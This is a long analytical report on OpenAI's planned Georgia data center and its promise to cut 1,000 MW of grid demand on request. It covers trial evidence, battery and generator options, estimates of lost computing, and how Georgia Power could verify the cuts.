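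The trials provide much less evidence about the largest training runs. The biggest training job in Phoenix used 64 chips, and no job in London could have used more than 96, while a leading company's pretraining run can use tens of thousands. Colangelo and colleagues found that moderate power caps slowed their pretraining jobs more than their fine-tuning or inference jobs. A campus running one enormous job would have fewer ways to cut power than the London cluster, where the software could choose among dozens of small jobs.

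Evidence is also lacking on cooling and electrical equipment. Emerald AI and its partners acknowledge that a 100 MW site would have to coordinate power, airflow and cooling across thousands of chips, and Colangelo and colleagues call for larger trials with measurements from a whole data center. The London trial's 39 kW cut was also far too small to noticeably affect the grid's voltage or frequency, so the trial couldn't test how substations and nearby power plants would react to a cut of 1,000 MW.

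Neither trial had to satisfy paying customers. EPRI says the London cluster was not in active production during the tests, and NVIDIA describes the high-priority jobs there as simulated. In Phoenix, the partners chose the jobs and decided how much each could slow down. Paying customers might label far more of their work urgent, especially without a discount for flexibility.

The companies that reported these results have a stake in them. Emerald AI sells the control software, and the follow-up paper on London lists 13 Emerald AI employees among its 18 authors. NVIDIA sells the chips and has invested in Emerald AI. But National Grid and EPRI chose the London events and kept them secret, which makes it hard to dismiss the main result as rehearsed. A bigger concern is that Emerald AI and Nebius chose the computing jobs.

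A test at Aurora could settle some of these questions. Cutting a third of the site's load would shed about 33 MW, more than 800 times as much as London's 30 percent cut and about one-thirtieth of the cut planned in Georgia. A test of that size could show whether cooling power falls soon enough after chip power to be useful, and whether several electrical systems can ramp together. To learn how customers would react, Emerald AI would have to run the test while they were using the site.

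## Could batteries or generators make the cut instead?

The Georgia campus could cut its grid demand by 1,000 MW without slowing its computing if it had enough batteries or generators of its own. The utility measures only the power that crosses the site meter. If the campus is using 3,200 MW and its own equipment supplies 1,000 MW of that, the meter reads 2,200 MW, the same as if the operator had paused part of the computing.

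Georgia Power describes the cut both as the campus using less power and as the utility's right to deliver less energy to the site. The first description suggests less computing, but a campus running partly on batteries would also fit the second. OpenAI could combine the two methods, using batteries for the first few minutes and then slowing its computing.

### Comparing the equipment

The speeds and durations below are typical of each technology and don't describe any particular OpenAI site.

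| Equipment | Time to take over load | How long it lasts | Main cost | Local pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup batteries in or near the racks | Almost instant | Minutes | Small, if the site needs them for outages anyway | None |
| Large site batteries | Under a second | 2–4 hours | Rises with the hours of storage | None |
| Diesel generators | Tens of seconds | Until the fuel runs out | Hundreds of engines that rarely run | Exhaust and noise |
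| Gas turbines | Several minutes from a cold start | As long as gas arrives | A power plant and its gas supply | Exhaust and noise |

Backup batteries in the racks hold far more energy than the storage NVIDIA builds into its power supplies to smooth brief swings in power draw. At 65 joules per chip, that storage would total about 36 kilowatt-hours across two million chips, enough to replace 1,000 MW for about an eighth of a second. Each rack in the London trial drew about 43 kW. Running one for five minutes would take a 3.6 kilowatt-hour battery, with roughly a twentieth of the capacity of an electric car's. If about 23,000 of these racks switched to their batteries, the campus would draw 1,000 MW less from the grid.

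The racks would need to switch to backup power in small groups, so that the load fell at the rate the utility asked for, and then return to grid power gradually. Otherwise the switch could be as abrupt as the accidental one in Virginia in July 2024.

Large site batteries are easier to control because their operator can set their output directly. They are also fast enough for the frequency response services that a one-minute computing ramp would be too slow to provide.

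Diesel generators are the most common backup for long outages. The California Energy Commission's *Walsh Data Center* describes a planned 80 MW site with 33 of them. At that ratio, replacing 1,000 MW would take about 410 generators. If each made 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon, a reasonable figure for a large engine, they would burn nearly 290,000 gallons in four hours. The Walsh generators were to run only when the utility's supply failed. A site with similar permit conditions might not be allowed to start its generators when asked to use less power, because such a request isn't a supply failure.

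Gas turbines can run for days, but they help with a cut only if they have spare capacity when the request comes. A turbine that already runs at full power all year lowers the campus's ordinary grid demand but can't lower it further during a heat wave.

### Four hours or five minutes

Replacing 1,000 MW for four hours takes 4,000 MWh of storage, plus a margin for losses. At an assumed price of $200 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost $800 million, or 4 percent of the project's reported $20 billion cost. OpenAI would have to weigh that cost against the value of the computing the batteries would keep running.

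The batteries would then have to recharge, which would take at least ten hours at 400 MW. The contract covers 3,210 MW of service, according to the cover letter Georgia Power filed with it (Haswell 2026). If that figure is the most the campus may draw, a campus running at 3,200 MW would have only 10 MW left for charging. Unless its load was already well below the maximum, the campus would have to slow some computing after the event to recharge the batteries.

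Batteries that only had to cover the first five minutes, while the software slowed the jobs, would need much less energy:

1,000 MW × 5/60 hours = 83 MWh

This is about 2 percent of the four-hour figure, and it assumes that computing power doesn't fall at all until the five minutes are up. If computing power instead fell steadily over the five minutes while the utility wanted the full cut after one minute, the batteries would make up the difference, which would peak at 800 MW at the one-minute mark and total about 33 MWh.

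But the batteries must deliver this energy very quickly. An 83 MWh battery designed to discharge over four hours can supply only about 21 MW. A 1,000 MW battery designed for two hours would be powerful enough, but it would hold 2,000 MWh, 24 times what the bridge requires. Backup batteries suit the job better because they are designed to empty within minutes.

For a one-minute promise, batteries may be most valuable as a bridge until the computing load falls, because speed is the easiest thing to guarantee with batteries and the hardest with computing. A five-minute bridge would give the software time to choose jobs carefully and resend any commands that failed to arrive. Most training runs could also save a checkpoint in that time. Extending the bridge to six minutes for the largest models would take 100 MWh.

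Batteries could also cover the delay before the cooling catches up. Supplying 167 MW for those ten minutes would use 28 MWh, and the operator would not have to pause extra jobs.

Returning to full power would take more battery storage than making the initial cut. Restarting every paused job at once, with batteries filling the gap during a 50-minute ramp back to full grid power, would take about 417 MWh. Restarting the jobs in batches would take much less.

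### What OpenAI's partners have built

OpenAI's partners already have experience with on-site power, but mostly for opening campuses before the grid can serve them. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts 6,800 MW of generation that Stargate developers are building for their own sites.

At Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 360 MW gas plant and received it six days later. It ordered ten turbines in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025. It chose a type derived from aircraft engines because the larger turbines used in most gas power plants had waits of up to seven years. A grid-connected campus that kept a 360 MW plant idle for emergencies could start it to cover a little over a third of a 1,000 MW cut.

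The second Texas site, in Shackelford County, will run on gas engines. Cleanview reports that the developer, Vantage, ordered more than 670 of them, totaling 2,580 MW. Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to power new Texas data center off the grid* lists only 197 engines for everyday power and 13 for backup. The lower figure may describe an earlier stage of the project. Either way, a campus that runs entirely off the grid has no grid demand to cut, so its engines don't show how a site like Georgia's would respond to a call to shed load.

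In New Mexico, another partner plans to power a campus with 2,450 MW of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. In March 2026, the state's land office blocked the pipeline that would have supplied them.

These projects show how expensive on-site generation can be. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per 1,000 MW including the gas plants, while Cleanview gives $9 billion to $11 billion as typical for a data center building without its chips. Crusoe's plants have to power a site for years, so a backup plant for rare requests from the grid operator could be simpler, but it would still have to work on the few days it was needed. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that problems with power and cooling equipment took the Abilene campus offline for days at a time in its first winter. OpenAI has promised to help the grid at times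 of need, including winter cold snaps.

### What is public about the Georgia campus

The best evidence about Georgia comes from the county manager, Tim Callanan, who said at an information session on August 26, 2026, that OpenAI plans to use batteries rather than diesel generators for backup on the site, as reported in Effingham Herald's *AI Data Centers*. Georgia Tech experts at the same event said they didn't know what type of backup the campus would have or how much. OpenAI was not represented, so Callanan's remark is second-hand, and the plan could change.

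Even if the plan holds, a battery system built for outages isn't necessarily large enough for grid calls. Running all 3,200 MW for five minutes takes 267 MWh, while running it for four hours takes 12,800 MWh. The smaller system might be enough for a training campus, which mainly needs time to save its work in an outage. It could bridge a short gap, but it would run out after 16 minutes if it had to supply 1,000 MW by itself.

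Laura Taylor, who directs Georgia Tech's energy policy center, told the session that Georgia Power could call on OpenAI to "power down up to a whole gigawatt". Her description fits a cut in computing, but she was explaining the deal to residents and didn't have OpenAI's engineering plans.

The planning documents haven't settled the question either. The Current GA's *As Effingham County data center plan advances, next step is state evaluation* (2026) reports that the county's first filing for the state's review of the project left the energy supply section blank. In November, OpenAI's representative told county commissioners that the site plan was preliminary and that many engineering details would come later, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Effingham delays vote on site plan* (2026). The commissioners approved the plan on November 17, according to Van Brimmer's *Site plan for giant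 OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (2026). Even the storage that OpenAI offered to fund in its January 2026 Stargate plan could be elsewhere on the grid and not change the reading at the campus meter.

### Pollution, long events and drained backup

Residents near a data center have reason to object if it runs diesel generators whenever the grid is short of power. Ahmed Saeed, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told the Effingham session that using generators for more than backup would add to local air pollution and noise. The utility is most likely to ask for a cut on hot, still afternoons, which are often also the worst for smog.

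Regulators may struggle to judge the effect of so many engines. In North Carolina, environmental groups are disputing the permits for 649 diesel generators at an Amazon site, 592 of them for emergency backup. S&P Global reports that the dispute is over whether to split the generators' pollution between two "minor" permits, which are quicker to obtain, or count it all under one "major" permit. A Georgia campus with about 410 generators could face a similar dispute.

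Supporters of on-site generation can reply that the utility would otherwise burn fuel elsewhere. Georgia Power is adding a gas turbine of about 800 MW at Plant McIntosh, which is also in Effingham County. This reply is stronger for on-site gas than for diesel, because a modern gas plant generally pollutes less per megawatt-hour than diesel engines do. Batteries produce no local exhaust.

Batteries typically last two to four hours and become costly when an event is longer or repeats, according to Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius. Emerald AI sells software that competes with batteries, but the arithmetic supports the claim. Over ten hours, 4,000 MWh of batteries would supply only 400 MW of a 1,000 MW cut, and the campus would have to reduce computing to cover the other 600 MW. A southern cold snap can also make demand peak before breakfast and again after dark, which leaves less time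 to recharge than a summer night does. For a long event, OpenAI would do better to use batteries for the first few minutes and then slow its computing, which isn't limited by stored energy.

The campus could also drain its backup just before the grid fails completely, because grid operators call for cuts when supplies are tight and an outage is more likely than usual. If a campus had 4,000 MWh of backup and used it all during the evening peak, it would have none left for the night.

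A battery system sized to run the full campus for five minutes would leave much more in reserve. It would hold 267 MWh and have about 183 MWh left after using 83 MWh to cover the start of a cut. The campus would by then be drawing only 2,200 MW, so the remaining energy could run it for another five minutes. This works fully only if the batteries share a common supply, because a battery inside one rack can't help the rack next to it. With rack batteries, the operator could drain the ones attached to jobs it was about to pause and keep the others full for the work still running.

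## What does a cut cost in lost computing?

Cutting the Georgia campus's power by 1,000 MW for 50 hours a year would cost OpenAI roughly $75 million in lost computing, if output fell in proportion to power. The cuts would total 0.18 percent of the electricity the campus would use in a year at full load. The cost could be as low as $30 million or as high as $160 million, depending on which jobs the operator slows or stops and how long they take to restart. It depends even more on the number of hours, which the public terms of the contract don't limit.

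### Adding up the parts

A cut costs the operator the computing it doesn't do during the event, any work since the last checkpoint that it has to repeat, the time that stopped jobs take to restart, and any harm to users. Over a year, the total is:

C = N × [v × (k × X × (D + r/2) + J × (w + R)) + H]

| Symbol | Meaning | Simplest Georgia case |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost per year, in dollars | $75 million |
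| N | Number of events a year | 25 |
| v | Value of the computing that one megawatt-hour supports at full speed | $1,500 |
| k | Percentage of output lost, divided by percentage of power saved | 1 |
| X | Size of the cut, in MW | 1,000 |
| D | Hours at the full cut | 2 |
| r | Hours taken to ramp back to full power | 0 |
| J | Normal power draw of the jobs that stop, in MW | 0 |
| w | Hours of work lost since the last checkpoint | 0 |
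| R | Hours needed to restart | 0 |
| H | Harm to users in each event, in dollars | 0 |

The formula halves r because the cut averages half its full size during a steady ramp. It leaves out the ramp down, which lasts only a minute.

H is the hardest part to estimate. It is close to zero when the operator pauses training or slows chat slightly. But a business that loses service during a working day might ask for a refund or change supplier, which could cost OpenAI much more than the lost hour of computing. The estimates below set H to zero, so they are too low for any event that interrupts paying customers.

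### Does cutting power by 30 percent cost 30 percent of the work?

Lowering a chip's power cap usually reduces its power by a larger percentage than its speed, and the difference depends on the type of work. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues tested NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026). They found that a cap slows the calculating circuits but leaves the memory clock unchanged, so work limited mainly by memory speed slows little. An H100 kept its full memory bandwidth even when capped at 200 watts, less than a third of its 700-watt maximum.

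*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) reports how many tokens per second the same two chips processed while training and running an 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the loss of output compared with the 700-watt setting.

| Power cap | Reduction in cap | H200, training | H200, inference | H100, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 W | 14% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| 400 W | 43% | 35% | 25% | 16% |
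| 200 W | 71% | 74% | 76% | 64% |

Mild power caps reduce output only slightly, while very tight ones reduce it by about the same percentage as they reduce power. The H100 lost less output than the H200 in training too, with a loss of only 18 percent at 400 watts. The power savings here are measured as reductions in the cap, so the actual savings were smaller whenever a chip had been drawing less than 700 watts before the cut.

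Newer chips also lose a smaller percentage of their speed than of their power, at least at mild settings. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) includes a test of the manufacturer's power-saving profile on chips with a 1,000-watt limit. Energy use fell by 15.8 percent and output per unit of energy rose by 12.6 percent, which implies that output fell by only about 5 percent.

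The best result for a whole machine comes from a supercomputer. *Green500* (2026) describes a cluster that lost 11 percent of its performance when its operators capped the chips at 450 watts instead of 700. Power meters showed that the same calculation used 20 percent less energy. Since it also took longer, power fell by about 29 percent, nearly the 31 percent cut planned in Georgia. This gives a k of just under 0.4. But the test was a standard supercomputing benchmark, which works the chips harder than most AI jobs do.

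### Why the saving shrinks at the server

Emerald AI's staff have measured how different training jobs respond to power caps. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, made 131 training runs on up to 32 H200 chips. For each job they calculated a *power flexibility index*, the average over several caps of

(1 − P/P_max) ÷ (1 − T/T_max)

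where P is the chips' power, T is the number of tokens processed per second, and the "max" values are those without a cap. An index of 2 means that the job saves 2 percent of its chip power for every 1 percent of speed it loses.

The index ranged from 1.10 to 2.67, so every job lost proportionally less speed than chip power. The median was 1.27 for *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. For *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the median was 2.10 for fine-tuning and 1.43 for pretraining.

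The index leaves out the rest of the server. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does the Energy Go?* that components other than the chips used 41 to 45 percent of the energy in a server with two NVIDIA Blackwell chips. If chips use 60 percent of a server's power and the power used by the other components stays constant, k is 1 divided by 0.6 times the index.

| Way of saving power | k | Cost of a 50-hour year |
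|---|---|---|
| Caps, at the supercomputer's measured ratio | 0.4 | $29 million |
| Caps on mixture-of-experts fine-tuning | 0.8 | $60 million |
| Caps on mixture-of-experts pretraining | 1.2 | $87 million |
| Caps on dense training | 1.3 | $98 million |
| Pausing jobs, with paused servers drawing 30% of full power | 1.4 | $107 million |

For many training jobs, cutting the server's power by 10 percent reduces the work done by more than 10 percent. Of the methods in the table, pausing loses the most computing. To cut the campus's total load by 31 percent with pauses alone, OpenAI would have to stop about 45 percent of its computing.

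Combining power caps with pausing jobs reduces the loss a little. Suppose the operator caps every 700-watt chip at 600 watts and the jobs respond as in the H200 training test. Pausing enough jobs to complete the 31 percent cut would then bring the total loss of output to about 42 percent.

Capping the right jobs would help more. Colangelo and colleagues simulated clusters of 100 jobs that had to reduce chip power by 30 percent. Giving the deepest cuts to the jobs with the highest estimated index closed 63 percent of the gap between equal cuts and the best possible allocation. The jobs were small and each run lasted only half an hour, so the result may not hold for a run on 100,000 chips.

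### When a cap saves nothing

A cap saves no power if the chip is already drawing less than the cap allows. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, measured an H200 chip while it generated text with small models. In most tests the chip drew between 147 and 292 watts, so lowering the cap from 700 watts to 280 saved almost no power and changed its speed by less than 3 percent. An operator who relied on caps alone would shed hardly any load from this kind of work.

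Lowering the clock speed directly worked better, saving up to 32 percent of the energy used to generate text while slowing generation by less than 1 percent. But Ma and colleagues' software left the chip idle between steps, and a busy commercial service would leave it idle less. With many requests and long answers, the chip drew close to its 700-watt maximum, and a 280-watt cap then cut output by up to 44 percent.

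Computing can slow sharply once a power cap falls below a certain level. Luo and colleagues tested Blackwell chips on reasoning problems and found that they ran at the same speed under caps of 400, 500 and 600 watts, but were 3.1 times slower at 300 watts. An operator would need to know, before an emergency, the cap at which each kind of work slows sharply.

The operator also can't count on every chip to stay within a very low power cap. Ujeniya and colleagues found that an H200 capped at 200 watts drew about 250 watts when memory limited its work. In *AI Application Benchmarking*, AMD's MI300X chips didn't reliably stay within caps below 400 watts.

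The power cuts that lose the least computing may not be available during an event. If a chip can use much less power and lose almost no speed, a company short of electricity has good reason to run it that way all year and use the spare power for more chips. A grid call would then start from the efficient setting, where further cuts lose more output. In the H200 inference test, lowering the cap from 700 to 500 watts, a 29 percent cut, reduced output by 15 percent. Lowering it from 500 to 300 watts, a 40 percent cut, reduced output by another 39 percent. The supercomputer's k of 0.4 is therefore probably too optimistic for a campus that already runs its chips efficiently.

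### Hours and dollars in Georgia

At full load, the campus would use about 28 million MWh a year (3,200 MW × 8,760 hours). It won't use that much until the last phase of its power arrives, which OpenAI expects by 2032.

OpenAI's deal with Oracle is a useful guide to the price of computing. In September 2025, OpenAI said the agreement, for up to 4,500 MW of data center capacity, was worth more than $300 billion over five years. Spread evenly, that is $13.3 million per megawatt per year, or about $1,500 per megawatt-hour. Rental prices for single chips give a similar figure. If a chip cost $3 an hour to rent and accounted for 1.6 kilowatts at the site meter, close to the London trial's figure with cooling added, the price would be about $1,875 per megawatt-hour.

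The Oracle estimate could be too low or too high. The sites will open gradually, and if only half the capacity runs on average over the five years, the estimate doubles to $3,000. Older chips rent for less, which could bring it down to $1,000 or below. The table uses $1,000, $1,500 and $3,000, with a k of 1.

| Hours at 1,000 MW | Energy not used | Share of the year's total | At $1,000 per MWh | At $1,500 per MWh | At $3,000 per MWh |
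|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20,000 MWh | 0.07% | $20 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| 50 | 50,000 MWh | 0.18% | $50 million | $75 million | $150 million |
| 200 | 200,000 MWh | 0.71% | $200 million | $300 million | $600 million |

OpenAI would also save on electricity, but this hardly changes the result. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, 50,000 MWh would cost $3 million, compared with $75 million for the lost computing. Ordinary electricity prices therefore give an AI company almost no reason to cut its load, even if they rise tenfold for an afternoon.

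### What restarts add

This estimate assumes that OpenAI makes the whole cut by pausing jobs, in 25 events of two hours each. It would have to pause jobs that normally draw 1,429 MW, because paused jobs still use 30% of their normal power. If each restart takes 33 minutes, as on Lablup's cluster, OpenAI loses another 786 MWh of computing per event. If each restart takes ten minutes, as Meta's engineers achieved before their newer design, the additional loss is 238 MWh.

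A 50-minute return to full power, under Southern Company's normal ramp limit, would have the same effect as 25 more minutes at the full cut. With that ramp and the slower restarts, the formula gives:

25 × $1,500 × (1.43 × 1,000 × 2.42 + 1,429 × 0.55) ≈ $160 million

This is more than twice the simple estimate, even though every job saved its work before stopping.

An unplanned stop also wastes the work done since the last checkpoint. The stop is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so every chip in the run loses, on average, half the interval plus the restart time.

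| | Frequent checkpoints, fast restart | Infrequent checkpoints, slow restart |
|---|---|---|
| Time between checkpoints | 33 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Average work lost | 16.5 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Restart time | 10 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Total time lost | 26.5 minutes | 99 minutes |
| Loss for a 100,000-chip run | 44,000 chip-hours | 165,000 chip-hours |
| Value at $1,500 per MWh | About $110,000 | About $400,000 |

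The first column uses Meta's timings and the second uses Lablup's. Neither loss is large for a company that spends billions on computing. However, if unplanned stops affected all 1,429 MW of paused jobs, each event would waste about 630 to 2,360 MWh, worth $0.9 million to $3.5 million.

Restarts matter most when the event is short. A 1,000 MW cut that lasts one minute saves 17 MWh, but if the operator makes the cut by stopping jobs, even the ten-minute restart loses 238 MWh of computing. In a brief emergency such as the failure of a power plant, capping the chips or freezing the jobs in memory would lose much less computing.

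### How much new load could the grid take?

The best-known argument for accepting this loss of computing comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025). It estimated how much new demand existing US power plants could serve if the new customers accepted brief power cuts. Grids have enough plants to meet the year's highest demand, so many stand idle the rest of the time. Across the 22 regions studied, which serve 95 percent of US peak demand, average demand was 53 percent of the peak.

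Norris and colleagues took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total exceeded the region's highest summer or winter peak in those years, they assumed the new customers would cut their use by the excess. They increased the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy it could use in a year.

| Limit on cuts | New load the US could add | Hours a year with some cut | Average event | Same share of energy at the Georgia campus |
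|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76,000 MW | 85 | 1.7 hours | 70,000 MWh, or $105 million |
| 0.5% | 98,000 MW | 177 | 2.1 hours | 140,000 MWh, or $210 million |
| 1% | 126,000 MW | 366 | 2.5 hours | 280,000 MWh, or $420 million |

The last column applies the simple $1,500 estimate to the full campus.

The percentages are easy to misread because they measure energy, not time. Half a percent of a year's energy equals about 44 hours of full shutdown, but in the study the cuts are spread over 177 hours because most are partial. The trade magazine T&D World described the 0.5 percent limit as about two hours a year, probably confusing the average length of a cut with the yearly total.

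For Southern Company's region, the study found room for 6,400 MW at the lowest limit and 9,300 MW at 1 percent. OpenAI's campus would take up half of the 6,400 MW. In the study, new load can fall as far as necessary, but OpenAI has agreed to give up at most 31 percent. On average, the new load had to fall by no more than a quarter in 60 percent of the hours with cuts, and by more than half in 12 percent of them. If every new customer had OpenAI's limit, the utility would need other supplies in the worst hours.

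The study leaves out the transmission network. A region can have enough power plants while the lines to a particular site are overloaded, and Norris and colleagues warn that their totals don't show how much load could connect. They also leave out how quickly power plants can start or change output. They note that slow cuts might require extra reserves, and that very fast ones could cause voltage problems nearby.

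Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The study doesn't count the reserves that utilities keep above their highest past peak. It also assumes that the new customers always run at full power, but a load that varied would need fewer cuts.

The 0.5 percent figure is also an average over nine years, so a customer that accepts it could face much larger cuts in a year with a severe winter storm. Demand from other customers has grown since 2024, and every new data center uses some of the same spare capacity. The study is good evidence that grids have spare capacity in most hours, but it doesn't guarantee that capacity to a particular campus. Norris and colleagues say that the US will still need new power plants and lines.

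### What does OpenAI get in return?

An earlier grid connection could be worth far more than the cuts cost. Norris and colleagues cite utilities where large customers face waits of seven to ten years. At $1,500 per megawatt-hour, running 1,000 MW of computing for one extra month is worth about $1.1 billion, as much as the campus would lose in nearly 15 years of cuts at 50 hours a year. This assumes the chips would otherwise sit idle. If OpenAI could install them at another site, an early start in Georgia would be worth less.

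Flexibility can also reduce *capacity charges*, the part of a power bill that pays for having enough power plants to meet peak demand. Some utilities would charge a campus less because it needs less firm supply. Others pay customers directly for being ready to cut their power use. Such a payment would have to reach $75,000 per megawatt per year to cover the simple estimate of lost computing for 50 hours of cuts, or $300,000 for 200 hours.

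The public terms of the Georgia deal don't show whether OpenAI gets any of these benefits. Georgia Power has not said that OpenAI's flexibility led to an earlier connection. The flexible 1,000 MW might lower the cost of service that OpenAI has promised to pay, but the pricing is secret. State rules also allow Georgia Power to set a minimum bill for large customers (Kann and Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*), so using less power during an event might not reduce the bill by much.

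The savings the companies advertise go to other customers. Georgia Power projects savings of about $950 million a year starting in 2029, Newsroom America reports, but that figure combines all its large customers and expected growth. Neither this projection nor the promise on household bills includes a separate value for OpenAI's 1,000 MW.

OpenAI probably gains something in return, since it would have little reason to offer to cut up to a third of its power use for nothing. The gain may simply be that Georgia Power was willing to serve such a large campus at all. Norris and colleagues describe arrangements in which the cuts end once the utility has finished upgrading its network. OpenAI's commitment is part of a 25-year contract, so the company could still be giving up computing long after the benefit of an early start has passed.

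### A few dozen hours, at the worst time

The argument that the cuts are trivial is that they take up a small share of the year. Cutting 1,000 MW for 50 hours is equivalent to shutting the whole campus for less than 16 hours, or 0.18 percent of the year. Lablup's busy training cluster spent nearly 20 times that share, about 3.4 percent of its time, outside large training sessions. A flagship run that stopped for all 25 two-hour events would lose 50 hours to the pauses and up to 14 more to restarts, delaying the next model by less than three days.

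The counterargument is that using the value of an average hour understates the loss, because grids come under strain on hot weekday afternoons and cold mornings, when many of OpenAI's American customers are at work. If computing in those hours were worth three times the average, the 50-hour estimate would rise from $75 million to $225 million. Heat waves also last for days, so the cuts could cluster in the week before a product launch.

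This objection is strong for live inference but much weaker for training, because training is worth about the same at 3 a.m. as at 5 p.m. The objection therefore matters more on a campus split evenly between the two, where sparing live users would mean pausing nearly all the training, even close to a deadline.

If the cuts total 20 to 50 hours a year, their cost looks small beside the value of the power connection, even if they come at bad times. At 200 hours, the cost could approach $1 billion a year on the same threefold assumption. The number of hours would also determine how OpenAI makes the cut. An $800 million battery system that could replace 1,000 MW for four hours would take about 27 years to pay for itself if it saved 20 hours of computing a year at the average price, but less than three years if it saved 200.

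## How would a utility check the cut, and what happens if it falls short?

If a campus was supposed to cut 100 MW for a two-hour event but kept that load running, it would save $300,000 worth of work, at $1,500 per megawatt-hour of computing. Georgia Power therefore needs to measure the cut without relying on OpenAI's own account. It could compare the campus's load with a baseline or with a firm service level, but either way it would need readings every few seconds to check that the cut happened within a minute. The documents published in July and August 2026 don't show which method the Georgia contract uses, how many hours of cuts it allows, or what OpenAI owes if it misses one.

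### Baseline or firm service level?

Under the baseline method, the utility estimates the campus's load from its average at the same hour on recent days, then credits the campus with the difference between that baseline and its actual load. A firm service level only requires the load to stay under a limit. The table compares the two methods for a limit of 2,200 MW. The baseline is 3,200 MW in every row except the last, where it is 2,900 MW.

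| Situation | Load without the request | Load during the event | Real cut | Cut credited by baseline | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full load, full cut | 3,200 MW | 2,200 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | Yes |
| A training run ended that morning | 2,600 MW | 2,200 MW | 400 MW | 1,000 MW | Yes |
| Several buildings closed for maintenance | 2,200 MW | 2,200 MW | None | 1,000 MW | Yes |
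| Full load, incomplete cut | 3,200 MW | 2,300 MW | 900 MW | 900 MW | No, 100 MW over |
| New buildings opened last week | 3,200 MW | 2,200 MW | 1,000 MW | 700 MW | Yes |

In the maintenance case, the campus complies with the limit without cutting anything, and the baseline credits it with 1,000 MW that it would not have used anyway. The limit gives the more sensible result if the utility is planning for a summer peak, because the utility has built enough supply to give the campus 2,200 MW and the campus is using no more than that.

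If a power plant fails that afternoon, though, the operator needs load to fall from its current level. A campus already at 2,200 MW can meet its limit without reducing its load. A baseline suits this purpose better because it is meant to measure the change, but it is an estimate. A 3 percent error in a 3,200 MW baseline is 96 MW, almost a tenth of the promised cut.

Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius allowed each dispatch signal in London to set either an absolute power level or a percentage reduction. If a contract allows percentages, it also has to specify the starting point, because a 31 percent cut from 3,200 MW leaves about 2,200 MW, while the same cut from 2,600 MW leaves about 1,800 MW.

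Both methods also need adjusting while the Georgia campus grows. A baseline calculated from recent days will be too low whenever a new building opens, and a 2,200 MW limit has no effect on a campus that still draws only 1,500 MW. For Georgia Power to get useful cuts before 2032, the limit would have to start lower and rise with each phase.

### How a customer can game the measurement

A customer can inflate a baseline by drawing more power from the grid than usual on the days or hours that count toward it. The Rumford Paper Company did this at a mill in Maine that had its own generators. The company turned the generators down while New England's grid operator was setting the mill's baseline, so the mill bought more power than usual. It then ran them normally and collected payments for a reduction it had not made. In 2013 the company agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return $2.8 million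 to settle a case brought by FERC.

An AI campus could do the same even more easily by running unneeded calculations, as some operators already do to smooth their power draw, or by charging its batteries just before an expected event. If the batteries were charging at 400 MW, stopping would look like a 400 MW cut.

Grid operators guard against this by averaging several days, leaving out days with earlier events, and limiting how much the load on the day of the event can raise the baseline. PJM's usual weekday baseline averages the four highest-load days of the five most recent comparable days. A utility can also require the campus to report planned shutdowns, so the utility doesn't pay for a drop that maintenance would have caused anyway.

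For a surprise call, the utility can compare the campus's load just before the signal with its load just after. A customer can't easily inflate its load for a signal it doesn't expect, though it might guess that one is likely on a very hot afternoon. The comparison becomes less reliable as the event goes on, because nobody knows how much power the campus would have been using three hours later without the call.

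A customer can game a firm service level by exaggerating how much power it would otherwise use. For example, a company that never expected to draw more than 2,500 MW could contract for 3,200 MW and offer 1,000 MW of flexibility. Its limit would then be 2,200 MW, so it would never expect to cut more than 300 MW. The usual safeguard is to base the credit on the customer's measured peak from an earlier year.

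A high minimum bill also discourages exaggeration. In a letter to Georgia's regulators about the OpenAI contract, the environmental group NRDC (2026), the Sierra Club and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy recommended that large customers pay for at least 80 percent of their contracted capacity, and perhaps 90 percent. For the 3,210 MW in OpenAI's contract, that is 2,568 to 2,889 MW, so the company in this example would pay for 68 to 389 MW that it never used.

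The letter also describes how Georgia divides the cost of power plants among groups of customers, based on their loads during the system's peak hour in each month of the year. A campus that cut 1,000 MW in those 12 hours would count as a 2,200 MW load in that calculation, even if it ignored every other call to cut. A minimum bill that covered the full cost of serving the campus would limit its benefit.

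Georgia Power would probably do best to use a firm service level for cuts planned around a forecast peak, and to compare the load before and after the signal in emergencies.

### Why a one-minute promise needs fast readings

Many electricity meters record average power over 15 minutes, which is good enough for billing but can't reliably show whether a cut took one minute or five. Suppose the campus's load starts falling steadily from 3,200 MW at the beginning of an interval and stays at 2,200 MW once it gets there. The average for the interval is 2,200 + 1,000 × 0.5/15, or about 2,233 MW, if the ramp takes one minute, and 2,200 + 1,000 × 2.5/15, or about 2,367 MW, if it takes five.

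| Reading | One-minute ramp | Five-minute ramp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the first hour | 2,208 MW | 2,242 MW | 33 MW |
| Average over the first 15 minutes | 2,233 MW | 2,367 MW | 133 MW |
| Average over the first 5 minutes | 2,300 MW | 2,700 MW | 400 MW |
| Average over the first minute | 2,700 MW | 3,100 MW | 400 MW |
| Load at exactly 60 seconds | 2,200 MW | 3,000 MW | 800 MW |

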